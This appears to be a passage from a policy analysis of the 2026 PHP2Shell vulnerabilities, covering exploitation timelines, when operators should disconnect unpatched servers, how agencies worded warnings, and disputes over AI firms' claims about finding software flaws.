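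Agencies were more careful at first. *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now* (gHale, 2026) reported that CISA had seen no exploitation when it published its alert on 21 October. On 22 October, German, Dutch and Japanese officials said they knew of no successful attack. A day later, *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that criminals controlling large networks of hijacked devices had joined the attacks, though no break-in had yet been confirmed.

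Many of the exploits in circulation did not work on ordinary servers. Volker Dusch, who worked on the fix for the PHP Foundation, found that several worked only on a specially modified copy of PHP. Spencer McIntyre of VulnCheck called many of the exploits "garbage and nonfunctional" (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*). The main obstacle to a working exploit was the protection that places a program's data at unpredictable addresses.

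On 26 October CISA added both flaws to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies until 29 October to patch them, but it would not say whether any attack had succeeded. Jones (2026), in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*, reported on 27 October that the AI company Perplexity had publicly confirmed a successful attack after recording an attacker running commands on one of its decoy servers. Marcus Hutchins of the security firm Expel considered this the best confirmation so far, and Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*, also cites his judgement.

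An attack on a decoy proves that the exploit works outside its author's laboratory, but it harms no customers and exposes no real data. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that large-scale attacks had still not appeared.

### Why a patch ends the secrecy

Attackers can compare a patched program with the old version to see what changed. They then work out what input would make the old code fail, build it, and try it on an unpatched copy. For an open-source program such as PHP, they can compare the source code. If they have only the compiled program, as in Chainguard's early release, they first have to translate its machine instructions into readable code.

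This used to take a specialist days or weeks. An AI model can now read the changes in a patch, suggest which ones affect security and draft test inputs. It can also translate machine instructions into readable code. Dusch warns that anyone can turn a patch, or even a finished program, into an exploit much faster than before.

The PHP case provides several recent timings:

| Time after the fix | What someone had achieved | Reported by |
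|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | A working exploit, by a team at the security startup Tolmo | Constantin |
| 2 days | A way past the unpredictable addresses, by VulnCheck | Greig |
| 4 days | Several more ways to exploit the flaws, by various experts | Greig |
| At most 6 days | A successful attack on a decoy server | Jones |

The first figure is Tolmo's own, and its exploit may have needed favourable conditions. The leaks also gave everyone a head start, so the times may be slightly too short. A confirmed attack on the Java flaw in November was also slow to appear, but the attacker Hido Cohen described needed only nine hours, so an agency shouldn't assume it has days.

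On the day of the PHP fix, Costin Raiu of the security firm TLP:Black predicted that the next step would be the "mass compromise of every vulnerable web server on the internet". AI had made part of the attackers' work much faster, but they still had to get the exploit past the defences of ordinary servers.

Operators were slower than the fastest researchers. The internet-scanning firm Censys counted about 42 million PHP services on the public internet. About 1 million had the fix on 22 October, and a little over 10 million had it by 27 October. Roughly three-quarters were still unpatched when the first successful attack became public. Many will stay that way, because the PHP project no longer updates versions older than 8.2. Of the 2.6 million hosts that reported their version to Censys, about 1.5 million ran a version with no fix. If an agency tells everyone to "patch immediately", many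 operators can't follow that advice.

### When going offline makes sense

An operator that can't patch yet can either go offline and accept the certain cost of an outage, or stay online and risk a loss from an attack. Going offline is worthwhile if the probability of a damaging attack before patching is higher than the cost of the outage divided by the loss it would prevent.

Suppose an outage would cost a public office 50,000 euros and a break-in 2 million. (These figures are invented.) The threshold is 50,000 ÷ 2,000,000, or 2.5%. If the risk of a break-in is 4%, staying online has an expected cost of 80,000 euros, which is more than the outage would cost, so the office should disconnect. If the risk is 1%, the expected cost is 20,000 euros, so it should stay online.

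For an unconfirmed flaw, the risk is the probability that the claim is true multiplied by the probability of a damaging attack if it is. The office can therefore work out how likely the claim has to be:

| Risk of a damaging attack if the claim is true | The claim must be more likely than |
|---|---|
| 2% | Even certainty is not enough |
| 5% | 50% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 25% | 10% |

An agency can therefore be right to recommend a shutdown over a claim it thinks is probably false, or to advise against a shutdown when it is certain that the flaw is real.

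The rule also shows when further checking is worthwhile. Suppose the agency thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true and that, if it is, there is a 5% risk of a damaging attack. The overall risk is 4%, so the office should disconnect. A successful demonstration would raise the risk to 5%, and an unsuccessful AI search that lowered the agency's confidence to 74% would reduce it to 3.7%, but neither would change the decision. Only evidence that could bring the probability of the claim being true below 50% is worth waiting for.

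#### Shorter outages and partial defences

The threshold also depends on the length of the outage. CERT-EU's warning came about 19 hours before the fix. If an outage costs the office 2,500 euros an hour, disconnecting for 20 hours costs 50,000 euros. Disconnecting only from the release of the fix until it is installed might take four hours and cost 10,000 euros, which lowers the threshold to 0.5%. Those four hours are also likely to be riskier than the earlier ones, because anyone can then study the fix. An operator who expects to update quickly will often do better to disconnect only when the fix is released, unless there is good evidence that attackers already have a working exploit.

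Partial defences can make a shutdown unnecessary. Barnes reports that PHP's maintainers worked with companies such as Cloudflare to have filters against the attack ready before the release. If a filter cost the office 2,000 euros and blocked half of all attacks, it would lower a 4% risk to 2%, below the threshold for going offline. CISA cautioned that filters give only partial, temporary protection, so the office would still need to patch.

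An agency can't do this calculation for everyone. A museum may lose almost nothing by closing its website for a day, while a hospital that takes appointments online may lose a lot. The museum also has less to lose from a break-in. A good warning includes the facts operators need to apply the rule themselves.

#### Were the PHP shutdowns a mistake?

In hindsight, the risk during the first two days was very low for most sites. More than 41 million PHP services were running affected versions on 22 October. If 2.5% had suffered a damaging attack, there would have been about a million victims. Nobody had confirmed any by the next day. Some break-ins may have gone unnoticed, but surely not that many.

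This does not make the shutdowns unreasonable, because the agencies had to decide on 20 and 21 October, when they could not know how hard the flaws would be to exploit. The BSI's vice-president, Thomas Caspers, admitted that the agency had expected attackers to move much faster. Government sites are also more attractive targets than the average PHP server. A small museum that closed its site for an afternoon probably made a sensible choice, even though nothing happened. There was a weaker case for long shutdowns of important services before the fix, because the public evidence that attackers had a working exploit was poor.

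Outages can also last longer than planned. ABC News reported that when Finland's government website came back, staff were still restoring missing content.

#### The cost of repeated overstatement

A warning that turns out to be exaggerated does harm beyond the outages it causes, because fewer people may follow the next one. Suppose an agency warns 1,000 organisations like the office above, and 800 disconnect, at a total cost of 40 million euros. No attack comes, and 50 of the 800 decide to ignore the next warning. If that warning concerns a real emergency with a 10% risk, each of the 50 will avoid an outage costing 50,000 euros but face an expected loss of 200,000. Together, they can expect to be 7.5 million euros worse off than if they had disconnected.

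Adding that to the original 40 million raises the threshold for the first warning from 2.5% to about 3%. The change is small, but it accumulates with each exaggerated warning. After ten of them, only 300 organisations would still respond, and the real emergency would cost 75 million euros more than it otherwise would.

Nobody has measured how many operators ignore warnings after a false alarm, but Jones reports that the security industry came under more scrutiny when the attacks it had warned of were slow to appear. By December, Irei was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the industry had overreacted.

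### How to word a warning

An agency can limit this harm by saying what it doesn't know. If it describes a danger as unconfirmed and the danger never appears, readers have less reason to feel misled. A warning should state what is confirmed, who confirmed it, what only the finder has claimed so far, and when the agency will publish an update.

CERT-EU did fairly well on the first three. It stated that no technical details were public, and cited PHP's notice for the scores and the release time. It attributed the possibility of remote code execution to "other leaks", and cited a social media post when it wrote that the flaws "could" affect all versions from PHP 5 onwards. But it claimed that the score of 9.2 indicated potential remote code execution without a login, which no one can infer from a score without the inputs behind it. CERT-EU gave the hour of PHP's release but didn't say when its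 own next update would come.

CERT-FR was even more explicit about the limits of its knowledge. It listed the risk as "not specified by the vendor" and said it had not validated the temporary defences it described. It was less careful about the affected versions. It listed every version of PHP from 5 to 8, including version 6, which was never released, and did not mark the list as provisional. It also named a feature to switch off, which helped operators but gave attackers a hint.

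CISA said in its first alert that it had not observed exploitation, which was useful because other organisations were already reporting attacks. But according to gHale, CISA also described the flaws in that alert as affecting all PHP installations that serve web requests. The PHP Foundation wrote that an attacker could run code "under the right conditions", which depended partly on the server set-up. CISA could have added that qualification, since the fix was already public.

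The catalogue entry of 26 October was the least clear of the official warnings. The catalogue covers failed attempts as well as successful ones, but many readers will assume that "known exploited" means an attack succeeded. Adding a field with the values "attempted" and "successful" would solve this without revealing any victims.

PHP's next critical release shows that a maintainer can say more without revealing the flaw. On 19 November, *Alert* (Paločková, 2026), a notice from the Czech research network CESNET, warned that a release was due between 15:00 and 15:30 local time. It said that the critical flaws required either a non-default configuration or an uncommon set-up, and that technical details would follow with the release. Most operators could therefore conclude that they didn't need to disconnect anything.

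With the information that was public on the evening of 20 October, an agency could have written:

> PHP's maintainers have announced two critical flaws, each with a severity score of 9.2, and plan to release a fix at 14:00 UTC tomorrow. Social media posts suggest that attackers could run commands on a server without logging in. We have not confirmed this, and PHP has not said which set-ups are at risk. We know of no successful attacks. Find your PHP servers now and have staff ready for the release. If you can't install the fix promptly, and a break-in would do you far more harm than an outage, consider disconnecting the server from the release until you have patched it. We will update this notice by 16:00 UTC tomorrow, or earlier if anyone confirms a successful attack.

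## What unverified claims do to public trust

When an agency warns about a flaw it hasn't checked, it lends its credibility to whoever announced the flaw. In 2026 that was usually a company with a commercial interest. If the danger turns out to be smaller than announced, people may trust both the company and the agency less.

### Who gains from an alarming claim

OpenAI financed the August audit of PHP, according to *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026). It also sells the model that Calif used, and it helped to coordinate the response. OpenAI filed its 21 October announcement under both "Security" and "Product" on its website. Making the flaws seem more dangerous made the model look better and gave customers more reason to buy similar tools for defence.

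Wiz belongs to Google, which competes with OpenAI, so it had no reason to flatter OpenAI's model. But it sells protection against such flaws, so its statement that they were among the most severe "arguably in software history" deserves more caution. Firms that count attacks have a similar interest. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) presents its attack figures alongside the number of hours by which its own filter preceded PHP's fix.

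Security companies have long profited from fear of attacks. An antivirus firm could usually give its critics a sample of a new virus, but a company that has found an unpatched flaw has good reason to withhold its evidence.

News coverage can add to the problem. In *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, Sabin (2026) wrote that hackers could "easily exploit" the PHP flaws. Further down, the article quoted Wiz's researchers as saying that demonstrating an attack had required "an exceptionally complex chain of steps". Sabin also wrote that security researchers had been sceptical of AI-generated reports because many had turned out to be minor bugs or false alarms.

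### What the sceptics object to

Outsiders can't refute a claim whose evidence is secret. In June, Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos had broken into almost all of the US government's classified systems within hours, according to *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026), from the security consultancy IANS. IANS pointed out that a model that finds flaws within hours can't necessarily exploit them as quickly. Jake Williams, one of its experts, complained of a "clickbait headline" and noted that an attacker would first have to get onto a classified network. Warner is a senior member of the Senate's intelligence committee and may have seen good evidence, but the public heard the claim on a senator's authority and couldn't check it.

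Adrian Sanabria, another IANS expert, said that Mythos needs an expert's direction to find significant flaws and that no evidence had yet shown otherwise. But Anthropic reported in April that Mythos found almost everything without human help after the first instruction. Both could be partly right, since experts also build the tools that point a model at the right code. Outsiders can't tell from a patch or a CVE number how much this preparation mattered.

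Sceptics also complain that companies announce their successes without their error rates. This was a fair criticism of Anthropic in April, when it reported how accurate its severity ratings were but not how many of its reports were false. The criticism is less fair now because Anthropic's dashboard shows how many reviewed findings failed review, although outsiders still haven't reviewed most of the candidate findings.

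Another objection is that finding the flaws Anthropic showcased did not require such a powerful model. This objection is the easiest to test because those flaws were already public.

### Weaker models and the same flaws

The security firm AISLE tested the claim within two days of the announcement. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (Fort, 2026), by the firm's founder, reports that AISLE gave eight small or cheap models the faulty FreeBSD function, explained where its data came from, and asked them to look for security problems. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text).

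The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. Only one of the eight models identified the full problem, and another identified part of it. One model rated the FreeBSD flaw correctly but labeled the OpenBSD code safe.

The test's obvious weakness is that AISLE had already found the right code for the models. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, an online discussion of the test, compared this to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack. Fort acknowledges that the results are an upper limit on what the models would achieve alone and that some prompts contained hints, but replies that a well-designed system narrows the search in the same way before it passes code to a model.

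A reader then asked what the models would do with the repaired FreeBSD function. AISLE ran both versions three times on each of six models:

| Model | Found the flaw in the old version | Correctly called the repaired version safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
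| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The models were right in all 18 runs on the old version and wrong in 12 of 18 on the repaired one. Three of them reported a vulnerability in every run on both versions. Their success in the original test is therefore weak evidence of skill, although they identified the correct part of the function. GPT-OSS-120b could tell the two versions apart, but in another of AISLE's tests it called a harmless piece of code critical.

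False alarms matter much more in a search of a whole program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 10 are vulnerable, and a model flags all 10. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the others, reviewers get about 100 false alarms and only one report in 11 is real. At the rate of 12 in 18, they would get about 6,660 false alarms. (The true rate for ordinary code is probably much lower, because the repaired function looked so similar to the vulnerable one.)

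AISLE later built a scanner to do the narrowing automatically. Its *System Over Model* describes tests of whether the scanner could detect known flaws without flagging patched code. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* reports that the scanner had found the FreeBSD flaw with a small OpenAI model for under $100, and describes an outside attempt to do the same with two open models on about 50 files. Both models seemed to miss the flaw at first, but a second run cast doubt on that result, which shows that a single run is a poor test of what a model can find.

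None of the original tests involved building a working exploit. The small models could discuss how an attack might work but did not come up with the method Mythos used to get around a limit on the attack's size. Some proposed other methods, which AISLE did not try. Fort does not dispute that Mythos is very capable, but does dispute that its abilities are as exclusive as Anthropic implied.

AISLE has an interest here, since it sells a rival system. Even so, its test supports Anthropic's decision to keep the flaws' locations secret, because it suggests that a cheap model can spot a flaw once someone shows it the right function.

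### The dispute over FreeBSD

The FreeBSD flaw has attracted the most argument because Anthropic presented it as one Mythos had found and exploited entirely by itself. *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, a post on security consultant Davi Ottenheimer's blog flyingpenguin, objects that FreeBSD had patched the flaw 12 days before the launch, that someone else had already built a working exploit with Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6, and that Anthropic mentioned neither fact.

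The early patch doesn't count against Anthropic, since outsiders such as AISLE could test the claim only because the flaw was already fixed and public. The complaint about the earlier exploit seems mistaken, because Anthropic mentioned that exploit in its technical account and added that the older model had needed human guidance. The main difference between the two models is therefore autonomy, and outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for it. A participant in *Two more FreeBSD security fixes out of Anthropic Claude*, a discussion on FreeBSD's forum, relied on Anthropic's account even to identify Mythos as the model that found the flaw.

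Another objection is that the flaw resembled a much older one. In 2007 MIT patched a vulnerability (CVE-2007-3999) in its Kerberos login software, in a function with the same job and almost the same name as the one containing the newer flaw. Both functions copied part of a network message into a fixed amount of memory without checking that it would fit. Mythos may have learned this pattern from descriptions of the Kerberos flaw in its training data.

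If so, the find is less impressive as reasoning but just as important for security, because FreeBSD's users were exposed for 17 years while anyone could have made the same comparison. The resemblance suggests that AI models may be especially good at finding copies of known mistakes, an ability attackers would also find useful.

Public credits also suggest that Mythos had competition. According to Fort's *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*, three of the eight security advisories FreeBSD published in April 2026 credited Anthropic and three credited AISLE. Fort has also written that AISLE found six vulnerabilities in curl that Mythos had missed. These counts are small and leave out flaws that were still secret, including several more that Anthropic had reported to FreeBSD. But they show that agencies should not assume a flaw is safe just because only one company has the model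 that found it.

### Does later checking answer the sceptics?

AI developers mainly reply that secrecy protects users until a fix is ready, and that patches and CVE records then let anyone check what the company claimed.

There are strong reasons to keep a flaw's location and the input that triggers it secret, but they don't justify withholding the number of reports that reviewers rejected, the number of failed attempts or the amount of human help. An attacker could do very little with those figures, and a sceptic needs them to judge whether a success was typical.

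Later checking works well for individual flaws but badly for totals. Anyone who doubted in April that the FreeBSD flaw existed could look at the code, but maintainers had patched fewer than 2% of Anthropic's candidates by November. A company can get worldwide attention for "thousands of vulnerabilities" in April, and that audience may never learn that many were less severe than the company said, because the evidence appears months later in a table that mostly specialists read.

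A patch also can't show whether attackers already knew about the flaw.

### Did AI find the PHP flaws before attackers?

*Black October* (Scribner, 2026) quotes a carefully worded statement from OpenAI: "To our knowledge, frontier AI found these vulnerabilities before attackers did." How much reassurance this offers depends on what OpenAI could know.

How plausible OpenAI's claim is also depends on what counts as finding the flaws. A PHP developer had seen signs of one flaw in 2024, and the two exploit sellers with older attacks on PHP's memory limit may have discovered the 2026 flaws without telling anyone. The claim is most plausible if "finding" the flaws means showing that they were exploitable.

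Several firms that record attacks with decoy servers or filters have published the earliest PHP2Shell traffic they saw. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) describes Amazon's record, and OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) and GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) describe two others.

| Source of the record | Earliest related traffic (UTC) | Main limitation |
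|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 17 October | Amazon doesn't know whether the attempt would have worked on a real system |
| OffSeq | 20 October, 21:57 | The decoys are too simple for anyone to break into |
| GreyNoise | 21 October, 08:36 | The published figures start on 21 October |
| CrowdSec | 21 October, 10:37 | The filter had been running for only about 24 minutes |

All of this traffic came more than two months after Calif's report to PHP, so none of it contradicts OpenAI. But the dates partly reflect when the firms started looking. CrowdSec's filter did not exist in July, so it could not have blocked an attack then.

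One reliable recording of a working attack from before August would refute the claim, as would a copy of an exploit with a trustworthy earlier date, perhaps from a criminal's seized computer. To support the claim, the firms could search their stored traffic from earlier years for the patterns they now recognise, but only if they kept the full content of each request, which ordinary web server logs usually leave out.

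Even a thorough search might miss a careful attacker. Suppose 10,000 of the roughly 42 million PHP services on the internet were decoys that kept complete records, and an attacker had broken into 100 services chosen at random. The chance that at least one of the 100 was a decoy is 1 − (1 − 10,000/42,000,000)¹⁰⁰, or about 2%. An attacker who tried a million services would hit about 240 decoys. Finding no attacks in the decoys' records would therefore mean that an earlier mass attack was very unlikely, but it would barely change the estimated chance of a targeted one.

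For example, dozens of experts told Greig on 23 October, soon after the patch, that no attempt to exploit the bug had succeeded. Six days later, Greig (2026) reported in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that the security firm Dream had found 24 compromised firewalls, and that most of the attacks took place on 23 and 24 October. GreyNoise's decoys did not record a successful attack until 28 October. If Dream is right, a skilled group was breaking into real systems within about three days of the fix, while the large monitoring networks recorded only failed attempts.

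Outsiders can't fully check the claims in Dream's report. It described logs of successful attacks, but did not name the firewall's maker or say how the affected servers were connected to the US government. CISA declined to comment.

The most useful evidence about earlier attacks belongs to people who may never publish it. Cloud companies and operators of decoy systems have records of past traffic, and website operators have their own logs. Intelligence agencies and exploit sellers may know directly whether someone had a working exploit, but they have strong reasons to keep that secret.

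OpenAI's claim fits all the public evidence, but that evidence would look much the same if a careful attacker had used the flaws for years. So an agency shouldn't repeat the claim as fact. It could say which records were searched, what period they cover and what the search found.

### What is known about trust

Many people distrusted AI companies before any of these announcements. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, more than half of both US adults and the AI experts surveyed had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The question was not about security flaws, so the survey can't show whether claims like those about Mythos have increased that distrust.

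The best evidence on false alarms comes from weather warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in areas where more of the earlier warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. In a 2015 study, Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action, but people's own impressions of the false-alarm rate did not predict whether they acted.

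In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants used forecasts and advice to decide whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Slightly lowering the false-alarm rate made no significant difference to whether they followed the advice, but adding the probability of frost to the forecast made them more likely to follow it and improved their decisions. A cyber agency might likewise gain more from stating its uncertainty than from withholding a few doubtful warnings.

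These results may not apply directly to warnings about software vulnerabilities. Everyone can see whether a tornado arrived, but a successful attack can stay hidden for months. A patch is also worth installing even if no attack follows, so a warning that only tells people to patch is hardly a false alarm. Advice to take services offline is more comparable to a tornado warning.

Security staff already deal with many unhelpful alerts. For the 2022 study *99% False Positives*, Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic surveyed and interviewed people who monitor company networks. Many of the alerts these analysts dismissed were technically correct but had a harmless explanation. Curl's maintainers have had a very similar experience. But the study concerned automated alerts within companies, and people may take a rare warning from a national agency more seriously.

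Inconsistent terms probably contribute to distrust. Marcus Hutchins told Greig that some companies used "exploitation" for targeted attacks by skilled groups, while others used it for mass attempts with code that did not work. An operator who reads about millions of cases of "exploitation" and then hears of no victims could reasonably take the next report less seriously.

### Making claims easier to trust

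A public record could show what each company claimed and what happened afterwards. For the PHP flaws, some of the entries in early December 2026 might have looked like this:

| Claim | Who made it | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker can run commands on a PHP server without logging in | Calif | Confirmed by Wiz's exploits and later attacks |
| Firms had confirmed exploits "in the wild" before the fix | Chainguard | Probably wrong, since the firms had reported only attempts |
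| The October patch eliminates all variants | Wiz | Wrong, since PHP had to correct the fix in November |
| Someone has successfully attacked a PHP server | Sophos | Retracted by Sophos |
| AI found the flaws before attackers did | OpenAI | Unresolved |

This short list already shows that a company can be right about a flaw but wrong about its repair. The list would be even more useful after several years, because an agency could look up how often a company's urgent claims had proved correct.

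Parts of such a record exist. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* mentions a project at the University of California, Berkeley, that tracks AI agents' role in finding new flaws and ranks AISLE first in three of its eight categories. But rankings based on credited discoveries reward companies for true reports without penalising false ones. A firm that sends 1,000 reports to get 50 CVE numbers would rank above one that sends 45 reports and gets 40. The record should include rejected reports, duplicates and retractions.

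Companies could report those error rates themselves, separately for each severity level, and say who did the reviewing. They could also test their models on repaired code, as AISLE did after a reader's challenge. AISLE's first results made the small models look excellent, but the additional test was much more informative.

Agencies could state in each warning how they checked the claim. "We reproduced the flaw" would mean much more to an operator than "we are aware of reports", and neither reveals anything an attacker can use.

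Outside auditors could check what a company can't publish. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that, according to the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

These audits probably won't cover claims about vulnerabilities unless the standards add them. An audit of internal controls normally examines whether a company has sound procedures and follows them. The auditor might confirm that Anthropic has a process for reviewing its findings but not test the findings themselves. The commitments are also voluntary, and the auditors are due a month before the standards that would guide part of their work. Calif and AISLE are not among the six companies, although Wiz might be covered as part of Google.

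The standards could still close much of this gap by requiring each company to keep the evidence behind its public security claims, including the failures, and to let the auditor choose which claims to check. The auditor could then publish the share it confirmed, without revealing any unpatched flaws.
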